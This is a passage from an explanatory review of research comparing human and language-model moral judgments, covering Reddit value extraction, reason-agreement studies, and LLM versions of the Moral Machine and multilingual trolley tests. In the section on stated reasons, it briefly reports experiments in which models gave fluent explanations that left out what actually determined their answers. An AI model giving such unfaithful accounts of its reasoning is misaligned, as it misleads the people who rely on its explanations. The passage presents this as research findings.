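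The values relevant to a comment can include some that the writer didn't rely on. Someone who comments that a friend's feelings never excuse a lie is relying on honesty, but Kaleido could reasonably list both honesty and concern for the friend's feelings. In a human check of a sample of the GPT-4 examples, all three annotators approved 91 percent. That check covered values for situations, and Russo and colleagues report no similar check on explanations. They also adapted Kaleido to list only values, so a commenter's appeal to a duty appears in the results only if Kaleido expressed it as a value, such as family.

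Errors by the extractor, Kaleido, could make the values people mention look more varied than they are. Kaleido learned its vocabulary from GPT-4, so it probably handles other models' polished explanations better than forum comments full of slang and sarcasm. If it misreads those comments in many different ways, its errors will spread people's mentions across more values than they actually expressed.

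The 60 categories also overlap. They include care, compassion, nurturing, consideration, thoughtfulness and sensitivity, and welfare is separate from well-being. A model that always uses the word "care" to make a point adds to one category, while ten people who make the same point in their own words may add to five. The original clusters had a silhouette score of 0.09, where 1 means well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones. The research assistants then improved the grouping, but they were told to expect the whole task to take 30 to 45 minutes, which is less than a second for each of the 3,783 expressions.

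Language models write more uniformly than people. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that when models rewrote human texts, the style became less varied while the meaning stayed the same. Texts with uniform wording can therefore still express varied ideas. But *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which also found less varied phrasing in model texts, argues that a person is likely to express more ideas than a model in the same number of words. On that view, model texts lack some variety in content as well as in style.

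The instructions may also matter, because the models had to act as an impartial moral evaluator and give a concise explanation, whereas Reddit users wrote whatever they liked. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined that result in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt, although some remained after they allowed for this. They also found that different prompts reliably produced more diverse answers. Researchers could separate the models' habits from the effect of the instructions by giving people the same instructions.

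The length of explanations is another possible influence. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) warns that longer explanations contain more moral words, so counting words can mislead. Its repeat analysis, with a classifier less sensitive to length, found the same patterns. Russo and colleagues do not report a comparable test.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which did not use Kaleido, also found that models justify different verdicts in much the same way. The study collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Judge models placed each answer on Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86 percent of the answers, compared with about 20 percent for people. The average stage varied only from 5.28 on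 a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 on the trolley problem.

However, the human percentages are rough norms from earlier research, not answers to the same six dilemmas. A judge model may also assign a high stage to any text that mentions rights and dignity. The study is therefore good evidence that models use the same moral language everywhere, but weaker evidence that they rely on the same reasons.

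The models in the Reddit comparison probably name a narrower set of values than people do, but the extractor and the writing style could explain a substantial part of the difference. A simple test would be to have a model rewrite the human comments in its own prose, without changing the reasons, and run the extractor again. If the top ten values then made up far more than 35 percent of mentions, much of the original difference came from style.

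### When people and models choose from the same list of reasons

Having people and models choose reasons from a fixed list avoids the problems of extracting values from free text. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, used 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item and gave a reason, and seven models did the same. For three of the parts, the reasons came from fixed lists. The list for everyday wrongs had ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect, and annotators could choose several.

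Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88 to 89 percent of items. Four smaller open models matched it on 79 to 86 percent. The reasons matched less often than the verdicts. The table shows the average agreement between pairs. Where annotators could choose several principles, agreement is the number of principles both members of a pair chose divided by the number either chose. If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and promise-keeping, their agreement is one third.

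| | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Main problem with an excuse (same choice) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason in questions of justice (same choice) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Annotators' reasons match a model's only slightly less than they match another annotator's. In every row, the figure for an annotator and a model is between 83 and 89 percent of the figure for two annotators. Machidon and colleagues emphasize that the models' reasons match one another much more closely than they match people's, but people's reasons don't match each other closely either.

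The models' consistent lean toward "morally wrong" as a reason is clearer evidence. In the part about excuses, one character mentions a duty and another gives an excuse for not fulfilling it. In one example, a driver who is asked about paying a toll replies that the car is stolen. The three annotators and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the annotators called it irrelevant, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across this part, people chose "irrelevant" most often, in 37.9 percent of cases, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" in 57.0 percent.

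Some of this difference may come from how people and models read the form. Stealing a car is wrong and also has no bearing on the toll, but the form allowed only one answer. That explanation works less well for another item, in which someone refuses to walk the dog because they walked it yesterday. All the annotators labeled this excuse irrelevant, but several models labeled it morally wrong.

On everyday wrongs, harm was the principle that both people and the leading models chose most often, making up 41.3 percent of people's choices and 34.7 percent of the models'. The models chose respect more often than people did (25.7 against 18.4 percent) and chose truthfulness and promise-keeping less often. The percentages cover all items, so a small part of the difference comes from items on which the verdicts also differed.

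The study had only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, so one person's habits could noticeably shift the human percentages. Any two annotators gave the same verdict 88 percent of the time, so the study shows that models can side with the majority for different reasons on fairly clear cases. It compares models with majority verdicts, and its three votes per item are too few to test whether a model that matches a 60–40 split does so for the same reasons as people.

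### Recognizing moral content

Some research tests whether models can recognize moral content in a text, which is a different task from judging an act. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) used more than 250,000 annotations of about 100,000 tweets, news passages and Reddit comments. The annotators had marked which of five moral foundations each text expressed: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. These categories come from a psychological theory of the concerns behind moral judgment.

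The annotators often disagreed, so Skorski and Landowska used a statistical model that jointly estimates how likely each text is to express a foundation and how often each annotator misses one or marks one that isn't there. They then added each language model as one more annotator. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked in the top quarter. On average, the language models missed 19.4 percent of the foundations that the method estimated to be present, while people missed 52.7 percent. But the language models wrongly marked a foundation more often, in 16.1 percent of cases compared with 10.1 percent for people.

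These error rates depend on how the researchers decide what a text expresses. An earlier study by the same two researchers counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator had marked it. By that standard, the language models missed more foundations than expected.

A reader can recognize that "marriage is sacred" appeals to sanctity without agreeing with the statement. Judging an act also requires deciding how much each consideration matters. A model could recognize both the duty to the children and the loyalty to the brother in every comment on the tuition dilemma and still condemn the refusal in all 100 runs.

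The statistical method does not work for verdicts either, because it assumes that each text has one correct label and that annotators who chose another label made a mistake. For the tuition votes, it would assume that either the 55 people who accepted the refusal or the 45 who condemned it were mistaken. But the results do matter for the comparison of 60 values, because if people overlook half of the moral content that a model marks, the variety of values found in a set of comments depends heavily on who or what reads them.

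### Whether the stated reason produced the verdict

These studies all compare the reasons that people and models state, and a stated reason may have had little to do with the verdict. In the Reddit comparison, the prompt required models to print the verdict before the explanation, so the printed explanation could not have influenced the verdict.

Asking a model for its reasoning first does not reliably show why it reached a verdict. Kasat and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave fluent explanations that left out what had determined their answers. In their own tests, some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, argued from high principles but chose actions more typical of lower stages of moral development. Across all 13 models, though, reasoning and choice were strongly associated.

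According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), researchers can trace some causal links between a smaller model's internal representations, but not yet well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related concern that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

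People's explanations may also differ from what led them to their verdicts. According to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist theory, people usually reach moral judgments by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards. Reddit users also write for an audience, so they may pick the argument most likely to persuade others or earn upvotes, or repeat one from an earlier comment.

Researchers can test whether a reason explains a verdict by changing the story, without relying on anyone's explanation. If lying is the reason people condemn the man who went fishing, far fewer should condemn him when he tells his parents the truth. The same test works for a model, since it requires only the verdicts on both versions.

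## The Moral Machine experiment repeated with language models

The Moral Machine experiment varied imaginary car crashes to find out which details change people's verdicts. Edmond Awad and colleagues ran it as an online game about self-driving cars and published the results in *Nature* in 2018. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with dozens of language models.

### The human experiment

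In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the player chooses whether it stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. In a typical case, the car either runs over two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red light, or hits a concrete barrier and kills the man, woman and boy inside.

The dilemmas vary nine attributes at random. Six describe the characters:

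- species (people or pets)
- number
- age
- gender
- fitness (for example, athletes or large people)
- social status (for example, doctors or homeless people)

The other three are whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the car must swerve to spare them, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions, or about 17 each. With so many decisions, chance hardly affects the global averages. But the players were people who found the game and chose to play it, and their number does not make them representative of the world's population.

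### How the analysis separates the attributes

Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each attribute affects people's choices when the options differ in several ways at once. It produces an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each attribute. The AMCE for age is the probability that players spare a young group minus the probability that they spare an old one, averaged over the other differences between the groups. If players spare the young in 75 percent of balanced trials and the old in 25 percent, the AMCE is 0.50.

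Researchers can estimate the effects of several attributes from one set of decisions. In this invented example, old people are in the car's path in half the trials and young people in the other half.

| Group in the car's path | Trials in which players spare the young | Trials in which the car stays on course |
|---|---|---|
| The old | 85% | 85% |
| The young | 65% | 35% |
| Average | 75% | 60% |

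The effect of being young is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.50, and the effect of staying on course is 0.60 − 0.40, or 0.20. These simple comparisons require the young and the old to be in the car's path equally often. If the old were in its path in three quarters of the trials, players with the same views would spare the young 80 percent of the time. The estimated effect of being young would then be 0.60, because it would include some of the players' reluctance to swerve.

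When every trial sets one group against the other, the effect equals 2s − 1, where s is the share of trials in which players spare the first group. The published effect for sparing the young is 0.49, so players spared the young in about 74.5 percent of trials. An effect of 0 means the attribute made no systematic difference, and a negative effect means players favoured the other group.

### The first version for language models

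Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, adapted the experiment in five steps:

1. A program generated 50,000 random scenarios from the nine attributes, following the original rules.
2. It described each scenario in words, because the models could not take pictures as input. The text lists who would die and who would survive in each case.
3. The prompt asked which case was "better for autonomous driving" and told the model to choose Case 1 or Case 2.
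4. Takemoto discarded replies that did not clearly choose a case, and calculated the nine AMCEs from the rest with the original study's code.
5. He measured the distance between the model's effects and the human ones.

The last step treats the nine effects as coordinates of a point and takes the straight-line distance,

D = √Σ(hₖ − mₖ)²,

where hₖ and mₖ are the human and model effects of attribute k. A distance of zero means that all nine effects match.

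Takemoto tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model. These models are old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. To save money, he gave GPT-4 only 10,000 scenarios. The GPT models gave a usable answer about 95 percent of the time, PaLM 2 nearly always and Llama 2 about 80 percent of the time. A larger Llama 2 model almost never gave one, so he left it out.

Most of the models preferred to save people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as human players did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to the players' preferences and PaLM 2 was farthest. Three of the four models mildly favoured less fit people over athletes, whereas players favoured athletes. Players slightly favoured women over men and pedestrians over passengers, but every model except Llama 2 favoured both much more. GPT-4 also favoured people over pets, larger groups and law-abiding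 pedestrians more strongly than players did. Takemoto suggests that training may reward confident predictions, and that mostly Western training text may exaggerate preferences associated with Western cultures.

PaLM 2's slight preference for saving fewer people shows that an AMCE does not necessarily measure a value. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, the model often justified killing the larger group "because this will result in the death of fewer people". The stated principle matched the human preference, but the model applied it to the wrong group.

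### Labels and option order

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the test with Llama 2 and got almost identical results. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 either gave no usable answer or almost always chose (B), and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

A model that always chooses the second case should show no preferences in a balanced test. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's program had distributed the attributes unevenly between the two cases. Of the 8,342 scenarios that tested group size, 6,256 had the same arrangement. A model that ignored the story and always chose the same case would therefore show a group-size effect of 0.50, in one direction or the other.

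The imbalance matters less for a model that only weakly prefers one case. With the original labels, Llama 2 chose Case 1 in 53 percent of its usable answers, and that preference alone would produce effects of only about 0.03. GPT-4 chose Case 2 in about 64 percent of its usable answers to a balanced set of scenarios. If GPT-4 had the same bias in the first study, the imbalance could have shifted some of its effects by as much as 0.14.

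On the balanced scenarios, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still had preferences on several attributes, but many of these differed substantially from the published ones. Oh and Demberg also gave four open models 16 versions of the prompt, which varied the labels, option order, punctuation or a few words. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 in 12.6 percent of scenarios, and the three smaller models did so in 1.3 percent or less. Some answers would have changed even with a fixed prompt, because the models sampled them at temperature 0.6. But swapping the contents of the two cases changed 19 percent of the 70B model's answers, while changing only the separator between sections changed about 11 percent, so option order probably explains at least some of the difference.

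The same models reliably chose to spare everyone when that was possible, which shows that they could follow the instructions. Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral preferences are unreliable. Their evidence is strongest for the small models. The 70B model's preferences were more stable, especially for saving more lives and for saving people over pets.

### Model size, updates and reasoning

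*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), the first large study, appeared as a preprint in November 2024. It tested 52 models, including several versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. The commercial models and the open models with more than 10 billion parameters were relatively close to the human effects. Larger open models were generally closer than smaller ones, but newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones.

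Many models shared preferences with people but followed them much more strictly. Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto found effects above 0.9 where the human effect was about 0.6. By the formula above, those models spared the favoured group in more than 95 percent of trials, compared with about 80 percent for people.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance from the human effects by about 21 percent. Size accounted for about half of the variation among models in this distance, measured on a logarithmic scale. Release date made no detectable difference after allowing for size, but 95 percent of the models came from 2024 and 2025, too short a period to rule out slow improvement.

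Models that reason at length before answering were closer to the human effects than other models of the same size, especially among small models. The table gives the distances that his simplest equation predicts and the reduction from reasoning that his fullest equation predicts.

| Parameters | Predicted distance | Reduction with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 | 30% |
| 10 billion | 1.11 | 20% |
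| 100 billion | 0.89 | 9% |
| 1,000 billion | 0.71 | None |

As a baseline for these distances, a model that chose at random would have nine effects of zero, so its distance from the human effects would be the length of the human vector. That length is roughly 1.1, based on published human effects that range from less than 0.1 for staying on course to about 0.6 for sparing people over pets. A typical model with 10 billion parameters is therefore about as far from the human effects as random choice would be, and many smaller models are farther.

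Part of the improvement with size may also have little to do with morality. Takemoto generated the scenarios using the 2023 study's method. If the program was still unbalanced, small models that choose by position would appear to have preferences they lack, and larger models would look more human partly because their choices depend on the content of both options. The sizes of the commercial models are also estimates, because their developers do not publish them.

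Like the mean gap, the distance does not show whether a model's preferences are too strong or too weak.

Telling models to adopt a persona can change their choices considerably. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) asked models to answer as people of different backgrounds and compared them with the corresponding groups of human players. The models' choices differed more between personas than people's choices differed between groups, and political personas changed the models' choices most. A model can therefore exaggerate the disagreement between groups even if its average over all the personas is close to the human average.

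### What matching effects can hide

An AMCE is an average over many scenarios, so it does not show how divided a model's answers are on any one of them. Two hypothetical models could have the same AMCE but differ in this respect. Each judges 1,000 balanced scenarios many times, choosing whether to spare a young group or an old one. Model A spares the young in 75 percent of runs on each scenario. Model B always spares the young in 750 scenarios and always spares the old in the other 250, which differ from the rest only in incidental wording.

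| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that spare the young, first 750 scenarios | 75% | 100% |
| Runs that spare the young, other 250 scenarios | 75% | 0% |
| AMCE for sparing the young | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average agreement with itself | 75% | 100% |
| Mean gap if people split 75–25 on every scenario | 0 | 0.375 |

Both models match a human effect of 0.50 exactly, but if people split 75–25 on every scenario, only Model A matches the people.

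The human effect has the same limitation. It could also come from a public that unanimously spares the young in three quarters of the scenarios and the old in the rest. If those were the same scenarios as Model B's, Model B would match the public exactly, and Model A would show a division that doesn't exist among people. The original game varied its scenarios so much that most exact combinations of characters probably received few votes, which makes it hard to tell a divided public from one that is unanimous in each scenario.

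A difference between the model and human effects is more informative than a match, because it sets a minimum for the mean gap. Over a set of scenarios, the mean gap is at least the difference between the model's average share and the public's. Since the effect is 2s − 1, that minimum is half the difference between the two effects. For a model effect of 0.9 and a human effect of 0.6, the mean gap is at least 0.15.

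An effect near 1 also means that the model's verdicts are one-sided. If a model spares the young in 95 percent of runs, then on average at least 95 percent of its answers to the same scenario must be the same. If the human effect is moderate, the model is probably overconfident, but this is not certain, because people could be unanimous on scenarios where their preferences differ from the model's.

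A model with an effect near zero is not necessarily undecided, because its answer to any single prompt can still be almost completely predictable. One version of OLMo, an open model that Oh and Demberg tested, had effects close to zero on many attributes but chose Case 2 in 99 percent of trials.

Comparing human and model shares on each scenario avoids these problems. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* did this with dilemmas that were not about cars. It measured how often the shares fell near an even split, and people scored 0.6 while the Claude 4.5 and GPT models scored 0.2 or less. These models agreed relatively well with people's basic judgments, so measuring agreement alone would have missed how one-sided the models' shares were.

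### Uncertainty within single scenarios

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, measured the uncertainty of 32 open models on individual Moral Machine scenarios. They began each model's reply with the word "Case" and recorded the probabilities that the next token would be "1" or "2". Together, these two tokens had 98 percent of the probability on average, so any other next token was unlikely.

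Confidence varied more between models than between attributes. Most Gemma models were confident about nearly everything, while Llama models tended to be less confident. People strongly prefer saving more lives but are nearly indifferent between swerving and staying on course. Most models were about equally confident about both, so their confidence did not reflect that people largely agree on the first but not on the second.

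Kwon and colleagues divided a model's total uncertainty into two parts. If p is the probability of one choice in a scenario, its entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 for a certain choice and 1 for an even split. The total entropy is the entropy of the average p over all scenarios. The conditional entropy is the average of the entropies of the individual scenarios, and measures how undecided the model is when it knows the scenario. The rest, called mutual information, measures how much the choice depends on which scenario the model sees.

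The two invented models above have the same total entropy, 0.81, but differ in its two parts. Model A's entropy is all conditional entropy, because the model is uncertain to the same degree in every scenario. Model B's is all mutual information, because the model is always certain but chooses differently in different scenarios.

The researchers then added noise to the models through dropout, randomly switching off 5 or 10 percent of their attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. At 10 percent, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human AMCEs. Llama 3 70B, already the closest, went from a distance of 0.69 to 0.52, and Qwen3 1.7B went from 1.81 to 1.30.

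Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to reduced overconfidence, but their measurements make this doubtful. Dropout raised the mutual information but left the conditional entropy almost unchanged, so on average the models' answers to a given scenario were about as one-sided as before.

For the models that started farthest from people, noise may just have weakened preferences that were opposed to people's. Twenty-two of the 32 models started at a distance above 1.1, which is about what a coin toss would give, and a model moves towards that distance as its answers become more random. This can't explain the results for Llama 3 70B, whose distance fell from 0.69 to 0.52, further below that of a coin toss.

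A small check with human judges leaves the same doubt. Three annotators answered 100 of the questions, and dropout reduced Qwen3 1.7B's mean squared error against their average choices from 0.369 to 0.263. That is still worse than answering 50–50 to every question, which would give an error of at most 0.25.

### Objections to the dilemmas

The most common criticism of the Moral Machine is that it gave players no option to treat the two groups equally. In a study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, many people chose a neutral option when a similar dilemma offered one. People in the kidney allocation experiments also often preferred to toss a coin. Takemoto accepts that the original format may overstate some preferences.

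A forced choice can also hide why people are divided. If half the players always spare the young and the other half ignore age, and so spare the young about half the time, the effect will be 0.50. It will also be 0.50 if three quarters of players always spare the young and one quarter always spare the old. Players disagree much less in the first case, because none of them favours the old.

Defenders can reply that a car with no brakes must hit someone, so refusing to choose only leaves the car on its default course. That is a good reason to include forced choices, but not to leave out the option of choosing at random, which a car could also do. Takemoto answers that every way of measuring preferences has biases, so researchers should use several.

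Another problem with the language-model version is that it drops the replies closest to a neutral answer. Many of Llama 2's unusable replies said it could not choose because people would die in both cases. Oh and Demberg consider this a good response in principle, but the average marginal component effect (AMCE) excludes it.

The scenarios also state everyone's age, status and fate as certain, though no driver or car could know these things in a real crash. This makes the scenarios a weaker guide to how cars should behave, but it helps in comparing people with models because everyone judges the same facts. Voters who disagree about a Reddit story may be guessing at different facts.

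Players saw those facts in pictures and could tell at a glance which group was larger, but a model reads a list such as "2 girl, 1 boy and 2 women" and has to add it up. PaLM 2's explanations suggest that a counting error can look like a moral preference. Researchers could test the effect of the format by giving people the text version, or by giving pictures to newer models that accept them.

Finally, the models' training data may have included accounts of the experiment. Takemoto replies that his program can produce an effectively unlimited number of scenarios, so a model is unlikely to have seen the same ones, and that models from different developers show the same pattern. This is a good argument against models having memorized individual dilemmas, but they could still have learned the main results, which many articles summarize in a sentence: people prefer to save humans, larger groups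 and the young. A model that had learned only this rule would get the direction of each preference right but have no information about how many players disagreed, and would probably apply the rule too strictly.

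## Trolley dilemmas across languages and countries

The Moral Machine's worldwide averages combine answers from players in countries with somewhat different preferences. A model that reflected those differences might give different answers to users in Japan and Mexico who described the same crash. Most tests of this translate the dilemma into different languages and check how the model's choices change.

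### Western, Eastern and Southern countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, located players by their internet addresses and calculated the nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 players. An algorithm that joins the places with the most similar effects produced three clusters:

- Western: North America and much of Europe
- Eastern: many Asian and Middle Eastern countries, such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
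- Southern: Latin America, France and some places with a history of French rule

The cluster names are only roughly geographical. According to KQED's *Should self driving cars have ethics*, the Southern cluster also includes Hungary and the Czech Republic.

Eastern players had a much weaker preference than the others for sparing the young and for sparing people of higher status, and Southern players had the strongest. Southern players also favoured women and fit people more than the others did, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Western players were the most likely to strongly prefer saving the larger group, according to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. The clusters hardly differed in how much they favoured pedestrians over passengers or law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers.

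The table gives four countries' scores from the experiment's website, as reproduced in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*. In each row, 0 is the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 is the strongest.

| | US | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more lives | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
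| Sparing higher status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

This scale makes the differences look larger than they are. Japan's 0.00 means that its preference for saving more lives was the weakest of the 117, not that its players had none. In Awad and colleagues' plots, national effects for sparing the young run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so players spared the young in about 70 to 80 percent of choices, depending on the country. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, found something similar in 70,000 people's answers to three other sacrificial dilemmas, where preferences followed the same pattern in every country but varied in strength.

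If a model's preferences varied between countries as people's do, nearly all of them would therefore keep the same direction, and their strength would change by a few percentage points.

### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) presents MultiTP, the largest multilingual test. It consists of 460 short Moral Machine scenarios, written in English and translated into 107 languages with Google Translate. Each scenario appears twice in each language, once with its two groups in each order, for a total of 98,440 texts.

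Most scenarios vary one of six attributes: species, gender, fitness, social status, age or number of lives. A test of age, for instance, might offer a choice between two girls and two elderly women. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence about whom the car "should save...", which makes the model less likely to refuse.

Jin and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They described each model's preferences by six shares, such as how often it spared the young. They measured misalignment as the straight-line distance between the model's shares and the human shares, as Takemoto had done with AMCEs. The score runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45.

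The human data are grouped by country and the model data by language, so comparing them requires a way to map languages to countries. For a country with several languages, Jin and colleagues propose averaging the model's misalignment scores in those languages, weighted by the number of speakers. If 60 percent of a country speaks a language in which the model scores 0.50 and 40 percent speaks one in which it scores 0.80, the country's score is 0.62. According to an appendix, the main analysis does not use this mapping. Each model's overall score is an average over languages, weighted by their number of speakers worldwide.

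The paper does not specify which human shares it uses as the target for a language spoken in many countries, such as Spanish. An average of the national shares, weighted by each country's number of speakers, would be a natural choice.

The table gives the overall scores of seven models. Language sensitivity is the standard deviation of a model's preferences across languages, apparently in percentage points.

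| Model | Misalignment | Language sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3 | 0.64 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.08 | 24.7 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 1.20 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.45 | 18.1 |

Random choice would score slightly above 0.5. Its distance from the human effects is about 1.1 across the nine AMCEs, but MultiTP compares shares, which halves the distance, and leaves out three of the attributes. By this measure, even the best of the 19 models was no closer to human judgments than random choice would be.

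The best models had the same general preferences as people. Averaged over languages, Llama 3.1 70B spared humans over pets in 87 percent of scenarios, the larger group in 80 percent and the young in 76 percent. It differed from people mainly by sparing women over men in 85 percent, whereas people favour women only slightly. GPT-4o mini had much more extreme preferences and always spared humans over pets.

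Jin and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 70B captures the nuances of human judgment probabilistically, while GPT-4o mini treats each attribute as a binary choice. But they ran every model at temperature 0, so the 76 percent is a share of scenarios and translations rather than repeated runs. It does not show how divided the model is on any one scenario.

### What changed with the language

Models seem to vary more between languages than people vary between countries. Even the lowest language sensitivity, 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE, amounts to about 6 percentage points per attribute if the figure combines all six attributes. The national shares for sparing the young span only about 10 points from lowest to highest, so their standard deviation can't be much above 5.

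The models' variations across languages also do not follow the country clusters. When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by Llama 3.1 70B's preferences, Dutch fell into the same group as Somali, Tamil and Hawaiian. The model gave animals more weight in these languages, but always chose humans in the other three groups. English shared a group with Chinese and Arabic, and German shared one with Bengali and Swahili. GPT-4's groups were different, and Spanish shared one with only Latin, Cebuano and Tajik.

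Some of this variation probably comes from wording. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of the opening sentence and tested two Llama 3 models on them in 14 languages. On average, two paraphrases led to the same choice 81 percent of the time. At least four of the five led to the same choice in 75.9 percent of cases, compared with the 37.5 percent expected from coin tosses. Fleiss' kappa was 0.56, which is moderate agreement.

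A translation changes far more words than these paraphrases did, so verdicts could easily differ between two languages without any difference in moral outlook. To separate the effect of wording from that of moral outlook, researchers would have to compare how much verdicts vary between languages with how much they vary between paraphrases within one language. Jin and colleagues do not report that comparison.

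Online workers rated how much of the English meaning each translation kept, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 88.6 percent of the rated languages averaged at least 3. But the ratings cover only 44 languages, and 11 of those had a single rater. Amharic, Polish, Albanian and Latin scored 2.5 or less. The ratings are also noisy, since English, which needed no translation, averaged 4.53, below Danish and Turkish.

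### Low-resource languages

Language models usually perform worse in low-resource languages, for which little training text exists. Jin and colleagues tested for this pattern by correlating misalignment with each language's number of speakers. The correlations for all 19 models were between −0.07 and 0.09, and none was statistically significant. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment score was 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, but 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.57 in Maltese.

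This is weak evidence that models work equally well in every language. The number of speakers is a poor proxy for the amount of training text, because some small languages, such as Icelandic, have a lot of written text for their size. A model can also get a better misalignment score by failing to understand a language. If it understood nothing and chose at random, it would score about 0.5, better than GPT-4's overall 0.81.

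Swapping the two groups left 87 to 99.5 percent of answers unchanged, depending on the model, so choosing by position cannot explain most of the results. But Jin and colleagues do not give those rates by language, so a model could have chosen by position in a few languages without changing its average much.

### Ten languages with the game's own translations

In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) tested models in the ten languages in which people could play the Moral Machine, without machine translation. They took the scenario texts from the game and had native speakers translate the instructions. They told each model that it was a self-driving car and must answer "1" or "2". Each model judged 6,500 scenarios per language, in sessions of 13.

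Five of the 12 models gave too few valid answers to analyse. Llama 2 refused every time. Failures also varied by language, from 1 percent of sessions in English to 30 percent in Korean and Portuguese and 38 percent in Arabic, so the English data are more complete.

Vida and colleagues report the root mean squared error over the nine AMCEs, which equals the straight-line distance divided by 3. Three small models with no clear preferences scored 0.32 to 0.34, which is a baseline for near-random answers. Only Gemini 1.0 Pro did better, at 0.30. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B scored between 0.36 and 0.40, and Llama 3 70B scored 0.67.

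In Vida and colleagues' study, Llama 3 70B preferred to save fewer people, and pets over humans. This conflicts sharply with MultiTP, where it was one of the three best models and spared the larger group in 83 percent of scenarios. The most likely reason is the difference in prompts. MultiTP asks whom the car should save, while Vida and colleagues had the model choose between outcomes in which the car runs over one group. A model that took "2" to mean "save group 2" would have all its preferences recorded in reverse.

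An exact reversal of the human effects would score 0.66, about twice as much as random answers and close to the model's 0.67. But reversal can't be the whole explanation, because the model had almost no preference on age or fitness. Vida and colleagues did not test for a reversal. They suspect that the system prompt explains why GPT-3.5 also preferred saving fewer people in their study but not in Takemoto's.

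In both multilingual studies, a model's preferences changed with the language. Vida and colleagues also compared the changes with the human clusters, which no model reproduced. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave less weight to youth and status in the Eastern languages than in the others, as people do, but both Llama 3 models gave them more.

Their way of assigning languages to clusters limits this comparison. They put each language in the cluster with the most countries where it is official, regardless of population. This made French a Western language, although France is in the Southern cluster, and left Spanish as the only Southern one. The ten languages can show whether a model's preferences vary by language, but a "Southern" result describes only Spanish.

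### Naming the country or the person

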